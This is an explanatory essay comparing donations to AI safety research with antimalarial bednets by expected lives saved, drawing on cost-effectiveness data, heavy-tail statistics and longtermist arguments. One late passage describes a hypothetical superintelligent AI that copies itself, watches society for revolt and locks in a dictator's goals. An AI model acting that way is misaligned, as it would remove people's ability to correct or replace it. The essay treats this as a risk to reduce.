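# Comparing AI Risk with Other Global Priorities by Expected Lives Saved

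## What the calculation multiplies together

Cause prioritisation means ranking the world's problems by how much good extra money or work would do on each. Health ministries do something like it when they divide a budget among diseases. Some charitable foundations do it across whole fields, and a few now compare risks from artificial intelligence (AI) with malaria. They usually compare causes by the number of lives that a given sum saves on average. This measure is familiar for malaria but strange for AI, because the harm is a catastrophe that has never happened and the number of lives depends on whether people who do not yet exist count.

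A donor with a million dollars can buy bednets, which protect sleeping children from malarial mosquitoes, or fund AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. After a few years, a statistician can estimate how many children the nets saved. The researchers can show the donor their papers, but nobody can identify a person the papers saved, and if no catastrophe happens, nobody will know whether the research prevented one. To compare the two on the same scale, the donor has to average over the possible outcomes.

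### Expected value and its units

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of 0.01 × £300 = £3. The holder gets either £300 or nothing, and £3 is the average payout over a great many draws. Similarly, an action with a 1% chance of saving 300 people saves three lives in expectation. The calculation doesn't settle whether that is as good as saving three people for certain.

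Health economists often count years rather than lives. Their unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The World Health Organization calculates a disease's total by adding the years people lose by dying early to the years of healthy life they lose to disability. This allows a comparison between drowning, which kills people but leaves few disabled, and cataracts, which blind people but don't kill them (Our World in Data, 2026). Lives can also be converted into DALYs, but the rate depends on whether later years count for less. *Long-lasting insecticide treated nets*, an Effective Altruism Forum post on malaria nets, puts one saved life at about 80 DALYs, or about 30 if each later year counts 3% less than the year before it.

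### Which catastrophes, and how large a fall in risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The forum essay *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who applied it to outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction risk is narrower, and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that the catastrophe is *premature* extinction, since humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because of the eventual heat death of the universe. Her examples of existential catastrophe without extinction include a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, and a totalitarian regime that uses new technology to control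 the whole world permanently.

People describe a fall in risk in either absolute or relative terms. If a risk goes from 10% to 9%, the absolute reduction is one percentage point and the relative reduction is one tenth. When a risk is small, even a large relative reduction is a tiny absolute one. Greaves and colleagues cite a 2007 estimate by Jason Matheny that a $20 billion deflection system could halve the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike this century, from one in a million to one in two million. The absolute reduction is one in two million, or 0.00005 of a percentage point. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) work with an estimate for pandemics in which spending $250 billion on health systems gives a relative reduction of only 1%. But they start from a higher risk, about one in 22,000, so the absolute reduction is one in 2.2 million, almost the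 same as for the asteroids.

Only the absolute figure belongs in the expected-lives calculation:

expected lives saved per dollar = (fall in probability × lives at stake) ÷ cost

The calculation combines the number of lives at stake, the reduction in the probability of extinction, and the cost. In the asteroid case, Greaves and colleagues put the lives at stake at 100 trillion, the number of future people they expect if humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting another billion years with ten billion people in each century. Reducing the probability of extinction by one two-millionth therefore saves an expected 50 million lives. Dividing the $20 billion cost by 50 million gives $400 per life.

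Because the inputs are multiplied together, a tenfold error in any one of them causes a tenfold error in the answer. Some inputs are more uncertain than others. A budget office can usually estimate the cost to within a factor of a few. Reasonable people's estimates of the fall in probability can differ a thousandfold, and estimates of the lives at stake differ by far more.

### The billion-dollar example

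Greaves and MacAskill apply the same method to AI. Their paper defends strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions today, so they need a case in which money plausibly changes that future. Their hypothetical programme costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century by at least 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000.

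The paper's figure is meant to be cautious. It starts from a probability of catastrophe at least ten times lower than the expert judgments the paper cites. The paper says that no hard quantitative evidence exists on what AI safety work achieves per dollar, so the figure rests on an assumption made for the sake of argument.

In their version, the catastrophe is anything "as bad as or worse than human extinction". The two AI disasters they discuss, a takeover by AI systems and a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent, could both leave a very large population in existence, and the loss would then be in how well those lives go. The billion-dollar example is easier to follow if the catastrophe is simply extinction, because "lives at stake" can then be taken literally.

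If only the eight billion or so people alive today count, a one-in-100,000 fall in the probability of extinction saves 80,000 expected lives, at $12,500 each. If the calculation includes the 100 trillion future people from the asteroid calculation, the same fall in probability, at the same total cost, saves a billion expected lives, at $1 each. Both results are averages over 100,000 cases. In 99,999 of them the programme makes no difference to whether humanity survives, and in the remaining one it saves everyone.

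The donor needs to know what her next million dollars would achieve, which may be less than the average million in a large programme. For example, on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, NASA's Spaceguard Survey found most of the large near-Earth asteroids for $71 million, and each dollar spent on finding the rest would lower extinction risk by less than a thousandth as much as each dollar already spent. Dividing a programme's total effect by its total cost gives her the right answer only if the last dollar does about as much as the first.

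### The bednet benchmark

The other side of the comparison is the cost of saving a life with antimalarial bednets. *Our Top Charities*, by the nonprofit charity researcher GiveWell, currently puts it at $5,500, an average for the money GiveWell directed to the Against Malaria Foundation in 2022–2024. At that price, the donor's $1 million saves about 180 people.

Providing one net costs only about $6, so the price of a life may look high. GiveWell (2021) explained the gap with a grant for Guinea, where it expected $4,500 to save one life:

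- The money delivers 1,001 nets, of which people use about 795. Each net in use covers 1.8 people on average, so 1,431 people sleep under one.
- Without the nets, about 12 of those people would die each year from any cause. With them the number is about 11.4.
- A saving of 0.6 deaths a year over the 2.1 years for which a net gives cover comes to 1.3 lives.
- Other funders respond to the grant by moving some of their own money elsewhere. After a deduction for that, one life remains.

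The result is also an expected value, and no one can say which of the 1,431 would have died. Unlike in the AI calculation, most of the steps are based on trials and mortality records.

The cost of averting a death with insecticide-treated nets varies by location and year. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* gave a range of about $3,000 to $8,000 across locations as of December 2023. Papers from around 2020 generally use $4,000 to $5,000. In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which it expects to avert 67,000 deaths at roughly $4,100 each. Even this estimate is quite uncertain. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) reports a sensitivity analysis in which the 75th-percentile estimate of cost-effectiveness is almost four times the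 25th.

Comparing nets with the billion-dollar example requires assuming, as Greaves and MacAskill do, that nets would keep saving lives at the same price with a billion-dollar budget. At $5,500 a life, a billion dollars would then save about 180,000 people. A budget of that size is now realistic for this kind of work. In *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, GiveWell says it expects its grants across all programmes to approach and possibly exceed $1 billion this year.

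The bednet benchmark covers only near-term effects. Greaves and MacAskill deliberately leave out any effects bednets have on later centuries through the descendants of the people they save, although they doubt that those effects would make bednets the best way to help the far future. The two sides of the comparison also count different kinds of lives. A bednet saves a child who already exists, while most of the 100 trillion lives in the larger AI sum belong to people who would never exist if humanity died out. Moral views differ on whether failing to bring someone into existence is the same kind of loss as a death.

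### Heavy tails

Wealth has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme cases hold a large share of the total, and the average can be a poor guide to the typical case. If a billionaire walks into a room with ninety-nine other adults, the average wealth in the room rises by about ten million dollars. Adult heights cluster around the average, so the tallest person alive would raise the average height in the same room by only about a centimetre.

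The contrast comes from whether influences add or multiply. When many independent influences add up, as they roughly do for height, the result is a normal distribution, or bell curve. When they multiply, the result is a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The tail gets heavier as the spread of that logarithm, σ, increases. With σ = 1 the top 1% of cases hold about 9% of the total, and with σ = 2 they hold about 37%. The essay *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* makes the same comparison with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where all cases are equal, to 1, where one case holds everything. The coefficient is 0.52 for a log-normal with σ = 1 and 0.84 with σ = 2. For a Pareto distribution, the best-known power law, it is 1/(2α − 1), where a smaller α means a heavier tail. Because "heavy-tailed"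 is a matter of degree, two people who both use the word may disagree a good deal about how much the extremes matter.

Writers in the debate over AI and other priorities may also be talking about different things. They apply the idea to charitable options, catastrophes and the size of the future population, often within a single argument.

Charitable programmes differ in how much good they do per dollar. If a small share of them does most of the good, a donor gains a lot by searching for those programmes. Researchers have measured many existing programmes, so we can estimate the distribution from data. GiveWell's four top programmes range only from $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved, but GiveWell selected them after a long search, so they don't show the shape of the whole distribution.

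The number of deaths varies from one catastrophe to another. *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* cites research in which war casualties follow a Pareto distribution, so a few very large wars can account for much of the killing. If deaths from pandemics or AI accidents follow the same pattern, most of the expected deaths may come from rare events larger than any so far. Historical records are of limited help because they cannot include human extinction, which would leave nobody to record it.

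The size of the future population can't be estimated from a sample, because only one future will happen, and estimates of it vary widely. Greaves and MacAskill list scenarios from 10¹⁴ future lives, if humanity stays on Earth for about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds settle the Milky Way. The largest scenarios make up nearly all of a probability-weighted average over such a range, even if their probability is low. Suppose someone expects ten billion people per century for a million years, then decides there is a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years. Her expected number of future people rises about a hundredfold.

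None of the three claims implies another. A donor could agree that charities differ enormously and that wars follow a power law, but still count only people alive today. She would then leave the whole range from 10¹⁴ to 10⁴⁵ out of her calculation.

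## How much better the best options are than the rest

Someone who works twice as hard for a charity can expect to do roughly twice as much good. If the best options do fifty times as much good per dollar as ordinary ones, she would do far more good by switching to one of them than by working harder. Effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of helping others, give this as a main reason for comparing causes. Such wide gaps would also make it less surprising if work on AI risk did far more good than work on malaria. Most of the evidence about these gaps comes from global health.

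### Ord's health data

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in a 2013 paper, *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, that some health programs do far more good per dollar than others. In his first example, $40,000 for fighting blindness can train one guide dog and its owner in the United States, or pay for surgery that cures more than 2,000 people in Africa of blindness from trachoma, an eye infection.

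Few real budgets allow that choice, so Ord turned to the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), a World Bank reference work published in 2006. He looked first at HIV and AIDS. By DCP2's estimates, antiretroviral drugs do 50 times as much good per dollar as surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer common in people with AIDS. Preventing transmission from mother to child does five times as much good per dollar as the drugs. Condom distribution does about twice as much as that, and education for high-risk groups about twice as much again. Overall, the best of these options does 1,400 times as much good per dollar as the worst.

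DCP2's estimates for its 108 interventions range from 0.02 to 300 DALYs averted per $1,000, with a median of 5. By these estimates, the best intervention averts about 15,000 times as many DALYs per dollar as the worst and about 60 times as many as the median. If funders split their money equally among the interventions, the top fifth would produce 80% of the benefit.

Ord warns that the true gaps may be smaller than the estimated ones. But even if the best interventions are only a tenth as good as estimated, and the worst are ten times as good as estimated, the best are still 150 times as good as the worst.

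The factor of 15,000 between the best and worst interventions in DCP2 matters only to someone who is funding the worst one. A donor who picks at random can expect the mean, which is 23 DALYs averted per $1,000. The mean is well above the median because a few interventions are excellent. The best intervention is about 13 times better than the mean, which is still a large difference.

### The same pattern in other fields

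Benjamin Todd, of the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, checked whether Ord's pattern holds outside DCP2. His survey, *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?*, compares the average of the top 2.5% of interventions in each dataset with that dataset's median and mean.

| Dataset | Top 2.5% against median | Top 2.5% against mean |
|---|---|---|
| Health in poor countries (DCP2) | 52 times | 11 times |
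| Health in poor countries (DCP3, the 2017 edition) | 38 times | 10 times |
| Health in poor countries (WHO, incremental costs) | 93 times | 16 times |
| Public health in the UK | 120 times | 15 times |
| US social programmes with positive effects | 68 times | 16 times |
| Education in poorer countries | 220 times | 20 times |
| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | 18 times | 8 times |

The top 2.5% of interventions are roughly 20 to 200 times better than the median and 8 to 20 times better than the mean. These ratios are imprecise because in some of the datasets the top 2.5% is only three or four interventions. Todd also found a smaller British dataset on schools where the top interventions were only 2.2 times better than the mean. Most of its figures come from meta-analyses, which pool many studies and so contain less random error. This may partly explain the narrow spread, in which case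 random error is widening the gaps in the other datasets.

### Why the measured gaps are too wide

Todd doesn't think donors can gain as much as the table suggests. He compares the data to a lottery. After the draw, one ticket in a thousand has paid a fortune and the rest nothing, but every ticket was worth the same when people bought it. The results of past programmes can likewise differ hugely in ways that nobody could have predicted when choosing among them.

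Todd's main concern is errors in the estimates. A programme can reach the top of a list because it is very good, or because the people who measured it happened to overestimate it. The next measurement will probably be lower. Todd cites the economist Eva Vivalt, who found that a typical study result differs from the average of earlier, similar studies by almost 100%. He also cites a method by the researcher Greg Lewis, which implies that the top interventions are about half as good as they look if estimates have a correlation of 0.9 with the true values. When Todd repeated the calculation with a correlation of 0.5, they were 50 times worse than they looked.

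DCP2 estimated that bednets avert 90 DALYs per $1,000. GiveWell's 2022 estimates were a little under $5,000 per life saved in some countries, or about 6 DALYs per $1,000 if a life counts as 30 DALYs. That makes nets about 15 times less cost-effective than DCP2 estimated. Todd thinks most of the drop came from correcting bad estimates, and some from donors using up the best opportunities. Nets are still among the best options GiveWell has found. The new figure is barely above DCP2's old median of 5 across interventions, but nobody knows how far that median would fall if GiveWell examined every other intervention as closely.

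The best opportunities also tend to get funded. Childhood vaccination was among the most cost-effective interventions in the data, but the Gates Foundation and other large funders already pay for almost all of it.

There are other reasons to think the gaps are wider. Malaria kills people in Burkina Faso at about 50 times the rate in India, so the same bed net does far more good in Burkina Faso. Researchers also tend to study programmes already thought promising. They rarely measure lobbying or basic research, which Todd believes have produced some of the biggest successes in the history of philanthropy.

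Todd guesses that the best measurable interventions in a field are 3 to 10 times better than the mean, with the lower end more likely. Including work that nobody can measure in advance, he would widen the spread by another factor of 2 to 10. By definition there are no data on such work, so he bases this on his impression of other people's estimates. In a 2020 survey by Lucius Caviola and colleagues, the median answer from experts in global poverty was that the best charity does 100 times as much good as the average one. Todd points out that the question was about the single best charity and that some respondents may have taken "average" to mean the median. Even so, he says it would be reasonable to prefer the experts' number to his.

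### Power law or log-normal?

Whether to keep searching for better options depends partly on how rare they are. Dickens (2025), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*, fitted a power law to the cost-effectiveness of the 93 interventions in DCP3. Under a power law, the share of options with cost-effectiveness above x is proportional to 1/x^α. He estimated α at 1.11, which means that options at least ten times as cost-effective are about 13 times rarer.

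The power law passed a standard test of fit, with a p-value of 0.79. The p-value here is the chance that data drawn from a true power law would fit the curve less well than the real data do, so a high value suggests a good fit. Dickens could rule out a normal distribution, but a log-normal distribution did just as well as the power law, with a p-value of 0.96, so the post's title overstates its result.

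Whether the power law or the log-normal is right matters mainly beyond the range of the data. If 1% of interventions exceed a given level of cost-effectiveness, those that exceed 100 times that level are about 170 times rarer under Dickens's power law, but about 50,000 times rarer under a log-normal with the spread that Todd reports for DCP3. If the power law is right, a donor who has found a very good option has a fair chance of finding a much better one by looking further.

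Estimation error makes the tail look heavier than it is. Dickens tested this by generating power-law data, multiplying each value by a random error, and fitting a new power law to the result. With an error of about 50%, a true α of 1.15 produced an average estimate of 1.11. With an error of about 100%, a true α of 1.8 produced the same average estimate. Under a power law with α = 1.11, the top 1% of options account for about 63% of the total value, compared with about 13% when α = 1.8.

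DCP2's estimate for nets was off by a factor of 15, much more than any error in these simulations. If errors that large are common in DCP3 too, the true tail could be much thinner than the fitted one. The good fit doesn't rule this out, because with samples of only 93, Dickens's noisy data usually passed the test too.

The exponent also seems to vary between fields. *Cost-effectiveness distributions, power laws and scale invariance*, a forum essay, estimated it at 0.6 for education, 1.02 for health and 1.8 for climate policy, using only the 20 or 30 best interventions in each. A commenter objected that drawing a straight line through a logarithmic plot, as the essay did, isn't a valid way to estimate the exponent, so these figures are rough.

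The essay uses a simple example to show why research is worthwhile when some options are much better than others. A donor has $10 and ten options. One does 100 units of good per dollar and the others do one unit each, but she doesn't know which is which. If she gives a dollar to each, she does 109 units of good. If she pays $8 to find out which is best and gives it the remaining $2, she does 200.

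### Whether side effects close the gap

Brian Tomasik, an essayist on effective altruism, thinks that people in the movement exaggerate how much charities differ in effectiveness. Among charities that a reasonable person might think important, he suspects that many differ by at most 10 to 100 times in the good a donor should expect from an extra dollar, and by about five times within a field. These estimates refer to what a donor would expect after years of study.

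His main argument is that side effects narrow the gap between charities. Suppose charity A does 1,000 units of good through its main work and charity B does 1. Each also trains staff, spreads ideas and influences other donors. In his example, these effects add 30 units to A's total and 6 to B's, so A goes from doing 1,000 times as much good as B to about 147 times as much. The numbers are invented, and the result depends almost entirely on the 6 units he gives to B.

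He adds that people and money move between causes. If 5% of the people a weak charity recruits later move to a strong one, recruiting for the weak charity is about 5% as good as recruiting for the strong one, before counting its other effects. He also expects a very effective charity to attract other donors, so any one donor's money matters less there.

Tomasik applies the same reasoning to the claim that work on the far future is 10³⁰ times more important than work on present problems. Almost any spending today has some effect on the far future. For the ratio to be 10³⁰, all the long-run effects of bednets, for example, would have to cancel out almost perfectly, which he finds very hard to believe. I think he is right about ratios of that size, but this is not a reason to favour bednets, because their long-run effects could be harmful.

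A reply, *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude*, objects that Tomasik adds effects that should be multiplied. Good logistics and skilled fundraising make everything else a charity does more effective. The post simulates charities with ten qualities, each scored at random from 0 to 10. Nearly all the charities end up close to 50 if effectiveness is the sum of the scores, but they differ by many orders of magnitude if it is the product.

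Tomasik answered in the comments that abilities may multiply but effects on the world mostly don't. Even if the value of peace depends on how much philosophical progress there is, any one charity changes each only slightly at most, and the product of two such small changes is negligible. The post's author replied that side effects often grow with the main effect, since twice as many nets should mean twice as many extra years of schooling. When that holds, the side effects leave the ratio between two charities that distribute nets unchanged. It is less clear that this holds between nets and AI research, whose side effects have little in common.

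### Programmes that do harm

Effectiveness can also be negative. Todd's survey includes a database of about 370 US social programmes from the Washington State Institute for Public Policy, and about 70 of them, or 19%, left people worse off overall. The harmful programmes had an average benefit-cost ratio of −8, and the worst 2.5% of them averaged −140. The helpful ones averaged 22, and the average across all the programmes was still positive, at about 16. Harmful results were rare in the health data, though researchers may not have studied the health programmes most likely to do harm.

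Kokotajlo and Oprea argue in *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020) that the usual reasons for expecting a few options to do enormous good are also reasons for expecting a few to do enormous harm. On their view, the worst interventions do orders of magnitude more harm than moderately harmful ones. If so, a donor looking for extreme options has to consider whether an option helps or harms as well as how large its effect is, and mistaking a harmful option for a good one can be worse than picking a mediocre charity.

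### The optimiser's curse

The option with the highest estimate turns out worse than estimated on average, even if no single estimate is biased, because it usually has both some real merit and an error in its favor. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose a hundred options are equally good and each estimate is typically off by a factor of ten. The option that looks best will typically appear about 300 times better than it is. With only three options, it will appear about seven times better.

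The expected disappointment shrinks as the true gap between the options widens. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulations changed the numbers but confirmed this pattern. They recommend combining each estimate with a prior, a view of how good such options usually are, and call this "disciplined skepticism".

GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), by co-founder Holden Karnofsky, applies this to giving. His example is a beer-rating site that adds ten imaginary reviews, each at the site's average of 3.66 stars, to every beer's real ones. A beer with a single five-star review then scores 3.78, while a beer with a hundred of them scores 4.88. Karnofsky thinks a rough estimate of a charity's impact should move a donor about as little as that single review moves the beer's score.

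He objects to treating a rough calculation as if it were the expected value, not to maximising expected value itself, and he doubts that anyone can usually write down the right prior for a charity. In practice he prefers to rely on judgement and favour options with strong evidence. Ord agreed in the comments that donors should adjust their estimates, but he questioned using normal and log-normal distributions for the most extreme cases.

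### Shrinking a million

If the prior and the error both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the adjustment is simple:

share of the estimate to keep = (prior spread)² ÷ ((prior spread)² + (error)²)

Suppose an option looks a million times (six orders of magnitude) better than the bednet benchmark. We can centre the prior on the benchmark, which is generous because GiveWell chose nets for being unusually good. The prior has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, close to the 0.96 Todd found in DCP2. Suppose also that the estimate has an error of three orders of magnitude, so it could easily be a thousand times too high or too low.

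The share to keep is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or one tenth, so six orders of magnitude become 0.6. The median of the adjusted distribution, called the posterior, is therefore only about 4 times the benchmark (10^0.6 ≈ 4).

However, the expected-lives calculation uses the mean, and the posterior mean is about 43 times the benchmark (nets). The mean is this high because the distribution has a long upper tail. The 0.6% chance that the option is more than a thousand times better than nets accounts for over a third of it. The prior mean was already 14 times the benchmark, so an estimate of a million times only tripled the expected value.

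A more accurate estimate would deserve much more weight. If its error were one order of magnitude, the median would be 1,000 times the benchmark and the mean about 3,800 times.

In the billion-dollar example with 100 trillion future lives, saving a life costs $1, compared with $5,500 for nets. With the same prior and an error of three orders of magnitude, that 5,500-fold advantage shrinks to a median of 2.4 and a mean of about 26. This adjustment may be too harsh, because Greaves and MacAskill had already chosen a cautious figure for the fall in risk, and shrinking it counts some of the same doubts twice. The calculation leaves out harmful options, since a log-normal distribution has no negative values.

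### What a power-law prior changes

Each further tenfold improvement is rarer than the one before by a constant factor under a power law, and by a growing factor under a log-normal prior. With a log-normal prior, adjusting for error in an estimate therefore keeps a fixed share of the claimed orders of magnitude. With a power law, the adjustment subtracts a fixed number of them, about 2.3 × α × (error)², however large the claim is. Here α is the power law's tail exponent, and the error is the estimate's standard deviation in orders of magnitude.

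With Dickens's α of 1.11 and an error of one order of magnitude, the deduction is about 2.6 orders of magnitude. This gives the million-fold estimate a posterior median of about 2,800, compared with 1,000 under the log-normal. With an error of three orders of magnitude, the deduction is 23 orders, far more than the estimate's six, so the option falls back towards the bottom of the prior's range.

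The mean depends heavily on the exponent. Keep the error at three orders of magnitude, and let the power law start at the benchmark, so that no option is worse than nets:

| Exponent α | Posterior mean, as a multiple of the benchmark |
|---|---|
| 1.8 (the essay's figure for climate policy) | about 3 |
| 1.11 (Dickens's figure for health) | about 28 |
| 0.6 (the essay's figure for education) | about 530,000 |

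When α is below 1, the value of better options grows faster than their probability falls. In the last row, the median is only about 6, and nearly all of the mean comes from a tiny chance that the option is better than the estimate of a million. A heavy-tailed prior can therefore support a very large claim, but only if the result depends mostly on possibilities for which there is almost no evidence.

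### Where the data stop

All of these datasets compare programmes whose effects could be measured, mostly within a single field. Todd believes the choice of cause matters more than the choice of programme, with gaps between causes of a hundredfold or a thousandfold even after correction. He bases this on a separate argument, not on the datasets in his survey. Dickens says he knows of no database that covers a more comprehensive set of causes. Commenters on his post suggested collections of estimates that include global catastrophic risks, but those estimates come from models, not observed results.

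None of the datasets covers work on existential risk, so there is no record of how widely such projects vary or how wrong the estimates tend to be. The spread of one order of magnitude in the worked example comes from health programmes, and a donor could reasonably think that options across all causes vary more. If she uses a spread of two orders of magnitude and changes nothing else, the posterior median rises from 4 to 70 times the benchmark, and the mean from 43 to about 108,000 times.

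## The case for letting future lives decide

Strong longtermists expect so many people to live after us, if humanity survives, that spending money to reduce the chance of extinction even slightly does more good than anything the same money could do for people alive now. They think work on existential risk would still beat bednets if a sceptical donor cut any estimate of its benefits by a factor of a thousand.

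### From Bostrom to Greaves and MacAskill

Bostrom made the argument in 2003, starting from total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare. A civilisation spread across space could hold vast numbers of people. Each year of delay in settling space loses some of those possible lives, but extinction loses all of them. He concluded that a utilitarian should worry more about whether humanity ever settles space than about how soon it does.

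In 2013 he wrote that, even on his most conservative assumptions, lowering existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point would be worth as much as saving 100 million lives. That reduction is one in 100 million, so the claim assumes a future of about 10¹⁶ lives.

Many people reject total utilitarianism, and Greaves and MacAskill try to show that their conclusion doesn't depend on it. They use the theory in their calculations, then argue that the result still holds if we are averse to risk, give priority to the worse off, or take a different view of the value of adding people to the world.

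Their thesis covers the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends its money or which career someone chooses. In those decisions, they claim, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future begins about 100 years from now. They claim only that other options do many times more good than bednets, not that bednets do little good.

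The argument also needs the moral premise that a benefit counts just as much if it comes later. Greaves and colleagues defend it with a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years' time and saving two people in a hundred years' time. If nothing else differs, it seems clear that we should save the two. Economists value a pound today more than a pound in ten years, but mainly because people expect to be richer by then, so an extra pound will matter less to them. That reason doesn't apply to pain, which is just as bad for the sufferer when the people around them are richer.

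Some people accept all this and still deny that anyone has a duty to act on it. Greaves and colleagues respond with the example of a child at a shallow pond. If she has lost her football in the water, a passer-by may reasonably decide to keep his clothes dry. If she is drowning, he has to go in, because he can do far more good for the same sacrifice. They think donating to longtermist work is closer to the second case.

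### How many people there might be

The population figures come from a working draft, Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021). For each scenario Newberry estimates how long civilisation lasts and how many people could live in each century, and multiplies the two. Greaves and MacAskill use six of his scenarios:

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
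| Earth, for as long as a typical mammal species lasts | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The smallest estimate of future lives is the best supported. The United Nations projects a population of about 11 billion by 2100, and Newberry assumes that it stays there for a million years, a guess near the middle of a wide range. The age of our species suggests that we would survive at least another 87,000 years if natural disasters were the only threat. Mass extinctions come once every 30 to 100 million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. Even the smallest estimate implies about a thousand times as many future people as have ever lived.

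The larger figures depend on energy. The Sun puts out about two billion times as much power as reaches the Earth, and Newberry scales up the population in proportion. For "digital life", meaning conscious beings that run on computers, he supposes that each would need about 20 watts, as a human brain does, and that they could use 1% of the available sunlight. Greaves and MacAskill argue that the leading theories of mind allow for such beings and that they would plausibly matter as much as we do.

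The table's two Solar System rows give different durations, although Newberry's text gives only one, about 25 million centuries. The entry for biological life in the Milky Way also looks wrong. Newberry says he multiplied the Solar System's 10¹⁹ lives per century by the number of stars in the galaxy, which is at least 100 billion. That makes 10³⁰ lives per century, 100,000 times the figure in the table. These errors don't undermine the argument, because Greaves and MacAskill end up using much smaller numbers.

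Suppose someone is 99.99% sure that humanity will never leave Earth, and gives the remaining 0.01% to biological life across the Milky Way. The Earthbound future adds 10¹⁴ lives to her expected population and the Milky Way adds 10³², so a scenario she considers almost impossible supplies nearly all of the total. If she also allows any serious chance of digital life across the galaxy, that scenario supplies nearly all of the total instead. It would add fewer lives than the Earthbound future only if she put its probability below one in 10³¹.

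Greaves and MacAskill think such confidence is unreasonable when nobody knows of a scientific obstacle to space settlement or digital minds. They ask how surprised you would be to learn that civilisation had spread across many solar systems, compared with how surprised you would be to win the lottery. Pessimism about the near term makes little difference, since even a 50% chance that nobody comes after us only halves the expected number of future lives.

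Newberry himself arrives at an expected future of around 10³⁰ lives. Greaves and MacAskill work with three lower estimates:

- The main estimate is 10²⁴. They believe that any reasonable estimate is at least this high. A 0.1% chance of biological life filling the Solar System would be enough to produce it.
- The low estimate is 10¹⁸, which needs only a one-in-a-billion chance of the same scenario.
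- The restricted estimate is 10¹⁴, the Earthbound figure, with no chance at all of space settlement or digital life.

They include the two smaller estimates because they take seriously the worry that, with the main estimate alone, the whole case would depend on tiny credences in speculative scenarios.

Newberry also considers the doomsday argument, a purely statistical reason to expect a small future. If we list everyone who will ever live in order of birth, it would be a remarkable coincidence for us to be in the first tiny fraction, so perhaps there won't be many people after us. One reply is that each of us was more likely to exist if the total number of people is larger, which exactly cancels the first effect. Newberry adds that the doomsday argument implies a Pareto distribution with an infinite mean for the total population, so even if the argument succeeds, it can't lower the *expected*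 number of people.

### Why some effects last

A large future matters to the donor only if she can affect it, and most effects seem to fade. Suppose a policy does one unit of good this century and half as much in each later century as in the one before. All later centuries together add one more unit, so it makes almost no difference whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a billion. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis, and they accept that it is true of some decisions.

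Their answer for other decisions is the persistent state, a condition the world tends to stay in for an extremely long time once it gets there. Greaves and colleagues compare it to a golf ball on a windy putting green. While the ball is on the grass, a nudge changes its position only until the next gust, but a nudge that sends it into a hole has a lasting effect. To help the far future, we need at least two persistent states, one better than the other, that the world has not yet entered but might soon. We also need a way to shift the odds between them. In a 2019 version of the paper, Greaves and MacAskill called persistent states "attractor states".

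Extinction is persistent because humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. Survival is also persistent, but less so, because a civilisation that escapes one catastrophe may not survive the next. This is one reason the philosopher David Thorstad thinks longtermists overestimate the number of lives at stake.

Greaves and MacAskill think that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could create other persistent states. Human regimes change partly because rulers die and rivals organise. A superintelligent system wouldn't age, could copy itself, and could watch all of society for signs of revolt. A dictator might hand power to a system built to share his goals. Such a system might keep whatever goals it had when it took control, for as long as civilisation lasted.

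### Where the AI figure comes from

The one-in-100,000 fall in risk in the billion-dollar example comes from two estimates. The first is the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of 352 AI researchers, published in 2018, and an older survey of attendees at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The median answer was 5% in both. The attendees had chosen to work on such risks, so they were probably more worried than most people, but this applies much less to the AI researchers. Greaves and MacAskill put expert opinion at 1–10% and then use 0.1%, which they think even a very cautious person should accept.

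The second estimate is that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two gives the fall in risk:

0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or one in 100,000

If a billion dollars lowers the risk by one in 100,000, each $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. In expectation, that $100 saves a trillion lives if 10²⁴ are at stake, or 100 lives if 10¹⁴ are.

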